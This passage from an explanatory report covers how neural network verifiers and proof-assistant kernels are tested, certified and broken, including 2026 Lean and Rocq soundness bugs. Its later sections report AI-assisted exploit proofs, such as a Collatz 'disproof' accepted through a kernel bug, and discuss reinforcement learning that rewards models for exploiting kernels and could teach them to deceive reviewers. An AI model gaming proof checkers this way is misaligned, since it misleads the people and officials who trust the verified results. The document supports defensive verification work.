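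The planted counterexamples are hidden only from the attacks that Zhou and colleagues tried. A verifier with a stronger attack may find them in the first stage, and the benchmark would then no longer test its proving stages. Zhou and colleagues recommend retraining the networks against any new attack that verifiers adopt.

### Answers that follow from the construction

Another way to get a ground truth is to start from a logic problem whose answer is already known. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester did this for SAT ReLU, a VNN-COMP benchmark that Kaulen and colleagues describe. He generated 100 formulas with yes/no variables, half of which can be made true by some choice of values and half of which can't. He then built a network for each formula so that a counterexample exists exactly when the formula can be made true. Without the 50 formulas that can't be made true, a tool could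 score perfectly by never reporting a proof.

In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) built 225 problems in which the property being verified holds, for reasons they could mostly work out on paper. In one type, two neurons receive the same number s but add different constants to it, such as 0.5 and 0, so the first neuron's output is never below the second's. If s can be anything from −1 to 1, the first output lies between 0 and 1.5 and the second between 0 and 1. A verifier that bounds them separately can conclude only that the difference is at least −1, although it is never negative. With many such pairs in a network, the proof becomes hard to find even though the answer is obvious to whoever built the network.

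Among five verifiers, α,β-CROWN did best, with proofs for 193 of the 225 problems. This score measures how much a verifier can prove but can't reveal false proofs, since a program that always answered "proved" would get all 225. The problems did reveal false reports of violations, which Troxell and colleagues attribute mainly to numerical tolerances. Some verifiers falsely reported violations when the allowed change was 99.9% of the smallest change that alters the network's answer.

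Troxell and colleagues reversed this last construction by allowing slightly more than the smallest harmful change, so that a counterexample had to exist. A popular verifier, which they don't name in their main account, wrongly reported proofs. The bug was in how it handled conditions joined by "or". For a picture of a cat, the property fails if the dog score, the truck score or any other score overtakes the cat score, and a proof has to rule out all of these. The developers have since fixed the bug. The ground truth is a little less certain in this construction than in the others, because the optimisation program that computes the smallest harmful change could itself have bugs.

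### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

VNN-COMP included a version of SoundnessBench in 2025 and 2026. In 2025 every problem in it had a counterexample, and the published description said so, adding that any reported proof probably meant a bug. Zhou and colleagues had mixed in ordinary cases to conceal which problems had counterexamples, but a team that read the 2025 description could have made its tool withhold proofs on the whole benchmark. The 2026 version has 60 problems on two networks, and its description no longer says that all of them have counterexamples.

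The organisers publish totals of incorrect results over the whole regular track. The totals don't separate the planted cases from the rest, and they combine false proofs with counterexamples that were missing or invalid. For the tools that entered in both years they are:

| Tool | 2025, exact check | 2025, tolerance of a millionth | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
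| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |

The tolerance added 433 errors in 2025, and the other totals show that all of them were proofs that the exact check had accepted. It isn't clear how many of these proofs were false. The organisers introduced the tolerance after noticing that, because of rounding, the same input could break a property on one machine and not on another. But the tolerance also changes what is being checked, as Ladner and colleagues point out, since a property can hold exactly and still fail with the tolerance. In 2026 a counterexample therefore had to break the property exactly, on a fixed software setup, to count against a rival's proof. A counterexample that missed by no more than 0.0001 wasn't penalised, but it didn't count against the proof either.

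SobolBox had by far the most errors in 2025. This is unsurprising because it samples the network's outputs, searches for the extremes, and reports a proof if it finds no violation of the property. Its author calls these results "high-confidence but unsound".

The 2026 numbers don't rank the tools by soundness either. Agate, a new entry, had 955 incorrect results, but its author blames a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples, so few of those results may be false proofs. The two competition reports list the same saved version of NeuralSAT. If that is accurate, its rise from 5 errors to 94 came from changes in the problems and the rules.

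Vibecheck, which took second place, had no recorded errors in 1,947 proofs. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak made it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming assistant, which wrote the verifier. Its record is encouraging but limited evidence that its proofs are correct, because an error is recorded only if a rival finds a valid counterexample, and most of the counterexamples rivals find are easy to find. SuperSimple, a basic entry that searches for counterexamples only with projected gradient descent, found 1,007 of them, while the winner found 1,182. So on most problems known to have a counterexample, a verifier with a good attack finds one and stops before it tries to prove anything.

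Both competition reports mention, as an idea for later years, using the known answers as ground truth where a benchmark has them.

### Fuzzing and bug reduction

Fuzzing means running a program on many random or slightly altered inputs and watching for errors. One way to fuzz a verifier is to test its bounds against random inputs. If the verifier has computed that a neuron's output lies between 0.2 and 0.9 for every input in the box, and a random input from the box makes the neuron output 1.1, the bounds are wrong. Ladner and colleagues describe a 2026 entry, ACT, that includes a check of this kind. The check doesn't require knowing whether the property holds, and it works on one layer at a time, so it can expose a bug even when the verifier would time out. However, it needs access to the verifier's internal bounds, and it can miss errors that affect only a small part of the box. It also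 can't detect when the verifier loses a case while splitting. ACT itself had 10 incorrect results in the competition.

Even with a network that triggers a false proof, the verifier's bug can still be hard to locate when the network has thousands of neurons. Zhou and colleagues mention DelBugV, a tool by Raya Elsaleh and Guy Katz that shrinks such a network while preserving the error, until only the small structure responsible is left. DelBugV needs a failing case to start from, which must be found through planted counterexamples or by chance.

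All these methods look for bugs in the verifier, and none shows that a particular proof is correct. The VNN-COMP organisers state a longer-term goal of requiring every tool to support each claim that a property holds with a proof that another program can check.

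## Proof certificates and the programs that check them

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. The VNN-COMP organisers do this too. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues ignored the outputs that tools had written in their counterexample files and recomputed them from the inputs. If a verifier reports that no counterexample exists, the licensing official has no input on which to run the network to check that result.

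A proof certificate is a record of the verifier's reasoning that a separate program, the proof checker, can go through step by step. If a sound checker accepts the record, the result holds even if the verifier has bugs. Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, considers this worthwhile only if the checker is much simpler than the verifier and there are strong guarantees that the checker's code is correct. The alternative is to prove the verifier itself correct, which Komendantskaya considers nearly infeasible for a mature verifier.

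### A proof worked by hand

Take a tiny network with one input x, between −1 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The output y is the distance of x from zero, so it never exceeds 1. The task is to prove that y can't reach 1.5. Simple interval bounds can't prove this, because they only place each ReLU between 0 and 1, and therefore y between 0 and 2.

Splitting on the sign of x does settle it. If x is zero or more, the first neuron outputs x and the second outputs 0, so y = x. If y reached 1.5, three inequalities would hold at once:

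- −y ≤ −1.5 (the output reaches 1.5)
- y − x ≤ 0 (what the network computes in this case)
- x ≤ 1 (the allowed range)

Adding the inequalities cancels both variables and leaves 0 ≤ −0.5, which is impossible. If x is zero or less, then y = −x, and the inequalities are −y ≤ −1.5, y + x ≤ 0 and −x ≤ 1. These also add up to 0 ≤ −0.5. The two cases cover every x, so y never reaches 1.5.

The certificate for this proof is a small tree, with the split at the root and one leaf for each case. Each leaf lists the numbers by which to multiply the inequalities before adding them, called Farkas multipliers. Here they are 1, 1 and 1, but they needn't all be 1. If the network doubled its output and the claim was that y can't reach 3, the first case would have −y ≤ −3, y − 2x ≤ 0 and x ≤ 1. The multipliers would then be 1, 1 and 2, and the sum would be the contradiction 0 ≤ −1.

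*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives the general test. Write the inequalities as Av ≤ b, where v is the list of variables, and let λ be the list of multipliers. The checker confirms that

λ ≥ 0, λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0.

The first condition is needed because multiplying an inequality by a negative number would reverse it. The second means that all the variables cancel, and the third that the right-hand side is negative. By Farkas's lemma, such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution, so every contradictory leaf has a certificate with only one number per inequality.

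### Proof production in Marabou

In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added certificates to Marabou. They knew of no earlier neural network verifier that had them. Marabou already worked much like the example. It turns a problem into linear equations, limits on the variables and a list of ReLUs, then uses the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear problems, to look for a contradiction. If it finds neither a contradiction nor a counterexample, it splits on one ReLU and tries both cases. These splits form a search tree, and the proof is a tree of the same shape.

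The multipliers take little computation to produce, because simplex itself works by multiplying equations and adding them together. Marabou only has to track how much of each original equation has gone into the current one. It stores one number per equation, and the checker fills in the limits on the variables. In the first case above, the equation is y − x = 0 and the stored number is −1, which gives x − y = 0. But x is at most 1 and y is at least 1.5, so x − y is at most −0.5 and cannot be 0.

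Some proof steps follow from the shape of the ReLU rather than from adding equations. For example, if Marabou splits on ReLU(x), it must still work out in the case x ≥ 0 that ReLU(−x) is 0. Marabou stores such a step as a lemma, together with the rule it applied and a certificate for the bound it started from.

The checker verifies the tree without searching for anything. It first compares the root with the problem. At each split, it confirms that the two branches are the two cases of a ReLU in the network. It checks each lemma against a fixed list of permitted rules, and at each leaf it computes the combination and confirms that it can't be zero.

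The 2022 experiments used ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Cordeiro and colleagues describe one property as requiring that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Marabou reported no counterexample for 113 of 180 problems. The proofs for those 113 had over 1.46 million leaves in total, or about 13,000 each. The checker rejected 77 leaves, roughly one in 19,000, in 16 of the proofs. Isac and colleagues passed these leaves to cvc5, a general-purpose logic solver with more reliable arithmetic, which confirmed that they were contradictory, taking no more than 20 seconds for each. Marabou's verdicts were therefore right, but its proofs contained errors, probably because of rounding. A rejected certificate is a reason to check the result again, but it isn't evidence that a counterexample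 exists.

Recording proofs added 5.7% to Marabou's running time on average, and checking them usually took less time than finding them. The total slowdown is probably larger, because the team had to turn off the bound-tightening methods that didn't yet support proofs. Marabou also simplified each problem before it started recording, so a bug in that step could lead to a valid proof about the wrong problem.

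### A checker with its own proof

The 2022 checker was a C++ program that used floating-point numbers, which hold about 16 significant digits. Rounding makes 0.1 plus 0.2 come out slightly above 0.3. If the largest possible value of a leaf's combination is exactly 0, there is no contradiction, but a rounding error could make that value slightly negative, and the checker would wrongly accept the leaf.

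Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, rewrote the checker in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. Imandra can store numbers exactly, so rounding errors in Marabou's stored numbers can't cause a false acceptance. Any multiple of a true equation is also true, so a slightly wrong number gives the checker a different true equation to test, and at worst the checker rejects a good proof.

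A year later, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, used Imandra to prove the following theorems about a new version:

1. If suitable multipliers exist, the inequalities have no solution.
2. If those inequalities have no solution, neither do the equations and limits they came from.
3. If the checker accepts a leaf, the inequalities at that leaf have no solution.
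4. The two cases of a ReLU split cover every possibility.
5. Each of Marabou's eight rules for ReLU lemmas is valid.

The first theorem is the easy half of Farkas's lemma, that a sum of nonnegative terms can't be negative. The harder half, that multipliers exist for every contradiction, matters for producing certificates but not for the checker's soundness. The team proved only on paper that Marabou's stored numbers can always be converted into the form the new checker uses.

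The paper leaves for future work a proof of the most important theorem, that no counterexample exists if the checker accepts a whole tree. The five theorems cover most of the reasoning such a proof would need, but a bug that made the checker skip a branch, for example, could still go undetected. The word "certified" in the paper's title therefore applies only to the core of the checker. The official would also have to trust Imandra, which, like other theorem provers, may have bugs.

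The Imandra versions are much slower:

| Test | C++ checker | Imandra checker |
|---|---|---|
| Five ACAS Xu proofs (2023) | 3 to 15 seconds | 311 to 2,210 seconds |
| 90 robot navigation proofs (2024), average | 0.05 seconds | 106 seconds |

In the second test, Marabou took about 0.92 seconds to solve a problem and write the proof, and checking the proof took over 100 times as long. Desmartin and colleagues think much of the slowdown comes from data structures they chose for being easy to reason about. The 2023 version had a faster mode that accepted lemmas, which make up most of a typical proof, without checking them. In its best configuration, this mode took two to three times as long as the C++ checker on four of the five proofs, and 20 times as long on the fifth.

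Both checkers accepted all 90 robot proofs. This is some evidence that the C++ checker is sound, though it also means that exact arithmetic changed no verdicts. The official could still reasonably use exact arithmetic. Her classifier would need 6,604 certificates, one for each photograph in the 66.04%. At 106 seconds each, checking them all would take about eight days on one computer, but her proofs would probably be much larger than the robot's.

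### Shorter proofs and other verifiers

Marabou stores lemmas as it finds them, and many turn out to be unnecessary. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that removes these by working backwards from each leaf. In the example, the contradiction uses only the upper limit on x and the lower limit on y. The program keeps the lemmas that established the limits a leaf uses, then the lemmas that those depend on, and so on, and deletes the rest. The best version reduced proof size by 37% to 82% and checking time by 30% to 88%, depending on the benchmark, and added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. But if a slightly harder problem forces the verifier to split on one more neuron in every branch, the tree doubles in size, so even an 82% reduction makes up for only two or three such neurons.

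Other researchers have tried to certify methods that Marabou's original format doesn't cover. Some verifiers replace a large network with a smaller, approximate one and prove the property for the smaller network. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a certificate in two parts. The first shows that the property holds for the small network. The second shows that the small network allows for everything the original can do, which is needed to extend the result to the original. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) describes a format that doesn't depend on any particular solver. Solvers export their multipliers as exact fractions, and small programs check them.

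The same idea could in principle work for α,β-CROWN, because the linear bounds it computes also come from multiplying and adding inequalities. The difficulty is the amount of data, since it would have to save the multipliers for every case it closes. It can process tens of thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor (GPU), according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026). It can also run with 32-bit numbers, which are less precise than the usual 64-bit ones, so some results that pass only narrowly might fail an exact check.

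In 2025, Isac and colleagues wrote that there had been "only a handful of attempts" at verifiers that produce proofs. The 2026 competition rules didn't ask for proof files, and Marabou didn't enter. α,β-CROWN's entry describes several ways of tightening bounds but mentions no proof output, so the official probably has no certificates to check for her 66.04%.

### The comparison with SAT solving

A SAT solver looks for values of yes/no variables that make a formula true. If it finds some, anyone can check them, but if it reports that none exist, checking that answer requires a proof. Suppose a formula requires "a or b", "a or not b" and "not a". The first two together imply a, which contradicts the third. A SAT proof is a list of steps about this simple, though there may be millions of them.

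The main track of the SAT Competition requires solvers to supply a proof whenever they report that a problem has no solution. This removes the incentive to guess found in VNN-COMP's scoring, because a guess comes without a proof. Some SAT proof checkers are also verified as whole programs. One, cake_lpr, has a correctness proof that extends to its machine code.

Neural network verification can't simply copy these rules yet. SAT proofs don't use fractions, so rounding isn't an issue, and most SAT solvers reason in similar enough ways to share a proof format. Neural network verifiers compute bounds in many different ways, and requiring proofs today would probably exclude most of them. Developers may still have a reason to add proofs, which might make their verifiers considerably faster. When a SAT solver reaches a contradiction, it identifies which of its choices caused it and avoids that combination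 in the rest of the search. Isac and colleagues suggested in 2022 that Farkas multipliers could let neural network verifiers do the same.

### Long proofs and wrong equations

Each split can double the number of leaves, so a proof for a network with 300 ReLUs could need up to 2^300 leaves, or about 10^90. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLUs, but their proofs averaged 13,000 leaves, so typical problems can be far easier than the worst case. A better proof format probably can't eliminate the worst case, though. If every true claim had a quickly checkable proof whose length grew no faster than some fixed power of the network's size, then NP would equal coNP. Most experts think the two are different, but nobody has proved it.

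Marabou's certificates also cover only piecewise-linear networks, such as those with ReLU activations. The networks on which Zhou and colleagues got false proofs from the 2023 version of Marabou were not piecewise linear.

The false proofs from α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT involved average pooling, which is linear, so certificates could have covered that step. A checker with correct equations for the pooling layers would have rejected the false proofs, but one that got its equations from code with the same pooling bug could have accepted a valid proof about a different network.

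Marabou's checkers take their equations from Marabou. Someone could write a separate translation from the network file, but they would have no exact definition to follow. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that ONNX, the standard file format, has no formal semantics. Its documentation defines convolution, the basic operation of most image classifiers, in one sentence: "The convolution operator consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output."

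## Errors in the kernels of proof assistants

Desmartin and colleagues left the main theorem about Marabou's checker unproved. Suppose a developer rewrites the checker in the proof assistant Lean and has an AI system write the missing proof. A licensing official then receives 40,000 lines that nobody has read. Lean accepts them, so her remaining doubt is whether Lean checked them correctly.

Proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are programs that check proofs step by step. Users state definitions and theorems in a formal language. To prove a theorem, they usually give commands called tactics, such as "simplify this" or "use induction", and large programs work out the detailed steps. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks the result.

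This arrangement makes most bugs harmless. In August 2026, Lean's developers reported fixing a tactic that could treat two ways of writing the same binary number as different values. In one case the tactic produced a wrong proof, and the kernel rejected it. If the kernel itself has a bug, there is no further check to catch a wrong proof it accepts.

People who look for kernel bugs usually try to prove False, a statement that has no proof unless the logic contradicts itself. Everything follows from a contradiction, so a kernel that accepts a proof of False can be made to accept a proof of any statement. Any accepted proof of False is a mistake, so kernel testers don't have to plant errors as Zhou and colleagues did.

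### Why AI systems write proofs in Lean and Rocq

Trail of Bits, a security company, reports in its blog post *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) that Anthropic has announced a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean. No person could check a proof that long, but a kernel can, which is why it is appealing to have AI systems write proofs in Lean or Rocq rather than English. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) proposes that the verifier check the answer and a human check the question.

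Proof assistants are also useful for reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for outputs that score well, because a kernel can score proofs without human help. But a model rewarded whenever the kernel accepts its proof is also rewarded for exploiting a kernel bug. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, two Lean and formal-methods specialists who sign as Max and Thomas worry that this could train models to deceive human reviewers as well as the kernel. Rute (2025) had warned on Lean's discussion forum that AI systems might exploit quirks of Lean to make a bad proof look believable, though he thought this had been rare so far.

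### The de Bruijn criterion

The Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn built Automath, one of the first systems for checking proofs by computer, in the late 1960s. A proof assistant meets the de Bruijn criterion, a design rule named after him, if it produces proofs that a small independent program can check. Someone who distrusts the assistant can then use another checker or write one.

Lean follows this rule. It stores each proof as data called a proof object, which users can export to a file. Leonardo de Moura, who started Lean in 2013 and is its chief architect, lists the small kernel and exportable proofs among Lean's main features in *The State of Lean* (2026). Chris Bailey has written an independent kernel called nanoda in Rust, and Mario Carneiro and others are developing another, lean4lean, in Lean itself.

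Isabelle and the smaller HOL Light use a different design, the LCF architecture, in which a theorem is a value that only the kernel can create. A tactic has to call the kernel to apply each rule, and the kernel can then discard the step. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, insists that this is an alternative to the criterion and not a way of meeting it. He complains of the moral superiority with which the criterion's supporters ask, "so you don't store proof objects?" But an official who wants a second opinion has some reason to ask, because without a stored proof she would have to run the whole development again.

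### What comparator checks

In their manual, Lean's developers distinguish honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which may be written to mislead the user. They count unreviewed AI-written proofs as malicious. Two blue ticks beside a theorem are usually enough reason to trust an honest proof, but not a malicious one, because Lean runs code from a file while processing it. That code could change what the notation means, add a theorem that the kernel never checked, or overwrite other files on the user's computer.

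For such cases they recommend a tool called comparator. Its documentation, Lean's *Comparator*, describes a procedure that for the official would go like this:

1. She writes the theorem, without a proof, in a file that only she controls. The developer supplies another file with the same theorem and a proof.
2. Comparator builds both files inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer that limits what their code can change.
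3. It exports the contents of both as plain data with no code in it.
4. It confirms that the two theorems are the same, along with every definition they use. If the developer has redefined "counterexample" so that nothing counts as one, the proof fails here.
5. It confirms that the proof uses no axioms beyond those she allows. These are normally Lean's three standard ones.
6. It runs the exported proof through Lean's kernel and, if she has turned on an option, through nanoda too.

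Trail of Bits made a short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem by exploiting an error in Lean's compiled code outside the kernel. The fifth step would catch it because the exploit adds an axiom to the list.

Comparator's guarantee holds only under certain conditions. The official must not have opened the developer's file in Lean beforehand, because that file might have altered hers. Any libraries her own file uses must be trustworthy. The sandbox must be secure, and the recommended command works around a known weakness in it that still needs a fix in Linux. The kernel must also be correct. If she turns on nanoda, a second kernel, only one of the two has to be correct, but the sample configuration has nanoda turned off.

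A Comparator challenge must also state the right theorem. In an example from the documentation, the solver has to determine whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, is true by filling a blank with a statement and proving it equivalent to the hypothesis. The intended answers are "true" and "false", but a solver can write the hypothesis itself in the blank and prove in one step that it is equivalent to itself. Comparator would accept this, so its developers want a further check, possibly by a person, on any challenge with such blanks.

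### The kernel errors of 2026

In March 2026, Tristan Stérin used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 to search kernels for errors. The search produced seven proofs of False in Rocq, two in nanoda, one in lean4lean and none in Lean's official kernel. Experts helped more with some systems than with others, so the counts can't be used to rank the systems. The lack of a proof of False in Lean's kernel was also weak evidence that the kernel had no errors, because between 22 July and 21 August, Lean's developers released fixes for at least eight errors that could have made it accept a false theorem.

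Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to find an error in Lean's kernel. The kernel skipped a check on "opaque" definitions, whose contents are hidden from other proofs, though it applied that check to ordinary definitions. According to Lean's notes for version 4.32.1, exploiting the error requires running malicious code in the same process as the kernel, and such code already has more direct ways to get bad proofs accepted. The error didn't affect Comparator, which runs that code separately.

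On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance, and both Lean and nanoda accepted it. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or multiply it by three and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. De Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026), which a user called skybrian excerpted on the forum Tildes, explains how the disproof was accepted.

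The error was in the kernel's handling of inductive types, which users define by listing the ways to build their members. A tree, for example, might be a node with a list of smaller trees attached. This definition is "nested" because it uses trees inside a list, and the kernel processes nested definitions by creating a simpler helper definition. If the original had a parameter that its members never used, the parameter was missing from the helper and the kernel never checked it. Lean's ordinary input stage does check it, so the false proof used custom code to send the definition straight to the kernel.

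Nanoda did check the parameter, but the copy that accepted the disproof was a week old and had an unrelated bug, which left a type's name unverified in another kind of expression. Kumar's proof used the place that Lean's kernel didn't check to hold an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and a fix had come out a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Lean's developers fixed their bug within hours and warned in the notes for version 4.32.2 that it "can be exploited even when using comparator".

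They then went through the kernel for similar problems. Their notes for version 4.33.0 list twelve changes, some of them precautions. Another of the errors got past comparator. Later in August they fixed three more errors that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported with the help of the company's internal models. These fixes appear in the notes for both version 4.33.1 and version 4.34.0, which followed in September.

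| Error in official Lean | First fixed in | Past comparator with Lean's kernel alone? | With a current nanoda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing check on opaque definitions | 4.32.1 | No | Not needed |
| Unchecked parameter in nested types (Collatz) | 4.32.2 | Yes | Stopped |
| Two errors, in the module system and in reserved names | 4.33.0 | No | Not needed |
| Failure to recognise some types as possibly containing statements | 4.33.0 | Yes | Stopped |
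| Comparisons whose result depended on earlier ones | 4.33.1 | Probably | Stopped |
| Wrong answer to whether something is a statement | 4.33.1 | Probably | Accepted |
| Overflowing memory counter | 4.33.1 | Unclear | Unaffected |

The "probably" entries are inferences. Nanoda reads exported proofs, so false proofs tried on it can be exported. Comparator passes the same kind of export to Lean's kernel.

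The error in comparisons let the kernel give different answers to the same question at different times, although no single answer was wrong. The kernel often has to decide whether two expressions are equal, and its test can miss equalities that hold. If it found that a equals b and b equals c, it stored the result that a equals c, even if comparing a and c directly would have returned "no". An OpenAI agent used this to construct two different proofs of False.

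The error that also made nanoda accept a false proof is more worrying, because comparator would probably have passed that proof even with both kernels turned on. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. If a number could be stored in a proof and extracted again, two proofs of the same statement could contain 0 and 1, and since the proofs are equal, 0 would equal 1. The kernel therefore has to distinguish proofs from ordinary data. It should have rejected certain badly formed expressions, but it classified them as non-proofs, so the number could be extracted. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean doesn't have this bug.

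All three errors that Selsam reported require a deliberately constructed input, so they pose little risk to a team that checks only its own ordinary code. The official is more exposed, because she receives her proof from a party that wants it to pass.

She also can't count on someone noticing. Reviewers of the Collatz disproof, including Claude, could see that it was a cheat, according to a comment on the wager by Max and Thomas. But the same kernel error could have been used to prove that a certificate checker works, and that theorem would draw less suspicion than a disproof of a famous conjecture because everyone expects it to be true.

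Max and Thomas have bet $256 on whether, within a year, a flawed AI-written proof will pass comparator, get attention from at least two experienced Lean programmers, and go 48 hours before anyone finds the flaw. Max bets that it will, because reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat. Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean code for a living, also expects cheating but thinks the community will catch it sooner. He argues that exploits tend to be brittle. For example, the bad definition in the Collatz proof produces an error when written as ordinary Lean source. This is good reason to think experts can expose a proof they suspect, but it is less reassuring about long proofs that nobody suspects.

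### More kernels or a smaller one

De Moura argues for several independent kernels in the essay *Who Watches the Provers?* and in the postmortem. He cites the Collatz episode as support, because the proof needed two distinct bugs to pass both checkers, and an up-to-date version of nanoda would have rejected it. Lean's developers have promised to invest in more independent checkers and more testing of them.

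The argument is strong for accidental errors, because two programs with different bugs will seldom fail on the same proof by chance. But an attacker can construct such a proof deliberately. Lean's developers note that a single proof could exploit their bug and an unrelated bug in the other checker, as Kumar's did. The attacker needs only one usable bug in each kernel and a way to combine them, and Stérin's search had found two in nanoda months earlier.

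Kernels can also share errors. Nanoda has a different author from Lean's official kernel and is written in a different programming language, yet in August the same trick got one false proof past both. Lean4lean had the Collatz error because its code for inductive types was ported from the official kernel.

Extra kernels also need testing. Joachim Breitner of the Lean team runs the Lean Kernel Arena, a public set of test proofs that developers can download and try on their own checkers. In the January 2026 discussion of the arena, a user asked about a "false positive" reported for the checker nanoda, which had accepted theorems whose statements weren't propositions.

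Paulson, one of the creators of Isabelle, responded to the Collatz disproof in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog Machine Logic, by asking why Lean's kernel has to do so much. He suspects the reason is the practice of storing proofs, because the systems that store them are the ones that seem to need everything in the kernel. He says he isn't gloating, since people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too and may find another tomorrow.

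Arithmetic shows why systems that store proofs might also have larger kernels. An LCF kernel can prove the result of a long multiplication by applying thousands of tiny rules and discarding each step, while a system that stores proofs would have to keep them all. If the kernel does the multiplication itself, the system can store only the answer, but everyone then has to trust the kernel's multiplication code. Lean's kernel also has built-in rules for inductive types and for evaluating functions defined on them. HOL Light's kernel is about 500 lines long and has no such rules. A program outside it builds trees and lists out of simpler objects, and the kernel checks every step, so a bug in that program leads to a failed proof rather than a false theorem.

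The errors from 2026 give considerable support to Paulson's criticism. The Collatz error and the clash of reserved names both arose in the machinery for nested types, which a kernel like HOL Light's doesn't contain. But a smaller kernel wouldn't remove every risk. The overflowing counter was in the software that Lean's kernel runs on, and a 500-line kernel would also depend on underlying software. Lean's users also couldn't easily change kernels, because an enormous library of mathematics is built on the present one.

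Breitner's lean-inductive-models, a newer tool, allows Lean to use part of Paulson's approach without being rebuilt from scratch. It translates inductive types into simpler forms so that a checker can confirm the translation, and it caught both exploits that the OpenAI agent built from the comparison error. Lean's developers have also made the kernel check some of the rules it generates for inductive types, which it previously added without checking. Both measures reduce the amount of code that has to be correct, and users can still run nanoda as well.

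If the official has to decide now, she should use the newest versions of comparator and nanoda together and keep the exported proof. When someone finds the next kernel error, she can recheck the same file with the corrected version. A valid proof will normally pass again, and one that depended on the error should fail.

### Proving a kernel correct

Researchers can try to prove that a kernel has no errors, rather than finding them one at a time. Lean4lean is a working checker, and a proof written in Lean aims to show that it follows the rules of Lean's logic. The proof is unfinished, and according to Thomas, nested inductive types are among the last parts missing. The Collatz error was in the kernel's handling of these types. Anyone who had tried to prove that handling correct would probably have found the missing check, because the proof would have failed. Thomas also complains that Lean's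 logic has no complete mathematical definition apart from "whatever the kernel accepts", so the proof has no fixed specification to meet.

The MetaRocq project is further along for Rocq. It formally describes Rocq's core language and provides a checker for it, with a proof in Rocq that the checker accepts exactly what the rules allow. The proof assumes that computations in the core language always finish, which Rocq can't prove about itself because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The proof also covers a separate checker, not the kernel that most Rocq users run, so it did not rule out Stérin's seven proofs of False.

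Simple logics have made more complete results possible. Researchers proved, down to the machine code, that the prover Milawa can never derive "true equals false". Kumar and his colleagues similarly proved HOL Light's logic sound relative to a formal account of set theory, then verified an implementation of its kernel. This led to Candle, a verified version of HOL Light that Kumar co-wrote. He has a commercial interest in showing that other kernels fail, because his company uses Candle and the Collatz disproof was partly publicity for the company's launch.

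Kumar's team did their proofs about Candle in HOL4, a related proof assistant whose own kernel could have bugs. Such a bug matters less than one in Lean's kernel would, because it could do harm only if the proofs about Candle happened to rely on it, and those proofs were complete before anyone submitted a theorem to Candle. A developer who wants a false theorem to pass can search Lean's kernel for a weakness and write a proof to exploit it. He can't exploit a weakness in HOL4 this way when he submits a proof to Candle, because HOL4 doesn't check that proof.

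## Whether the proof describes the running system and the right property

A correct kernel guarantees only that a theorem follows from the definitions it uses. For the licensing official's classifier, one definition describes the network and another describes the property. If the classifier runs on a phone that rounds its numbers, it computes a slightly different function from the one in the theorem. And if the property leaves out something that users need, the classifier can have the property and still fail them. The kernel can't detect either problem, because the proof is valid.

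### Rounding and the order of a sum

Computers often store numbers in a 64-bit format with 53 binary digits of precision. Every whole number up to 2^53, about nine quadrillion, fits exactly. Just above that only even numbers fit, so the computer rounds 2^53 + 1 down to 2^53. The result of a sum can therefore depend on its order:

- (2^53 + 1) + 1 gives 2^53
- 2^53 + (1 + 1) gives 2^53 + 2

A neural network adds up long lists of numbers in every layer. The order of addition depends on the processor, the software library and how many images the network handles at once, and on some machines it changes from one run to the next.

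Careful verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations. If the upper end of an interval doesn't fit the format, they round it up so that the interval still contains the exact answer. But Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that this makes the proof valid for the network computed in exact arithmetic, not for the floating-point network that actually runs. Suppose a neuron computes 1 + 1 + 2^53 − 2^53. A verifier that adds from left to right gets exactly 2, so its interval contains only 2. A machine that starts with 2^53 and then adds the ones loses both to rounding, so after subtracting 2^53 it gets 0, which is outside the interval.

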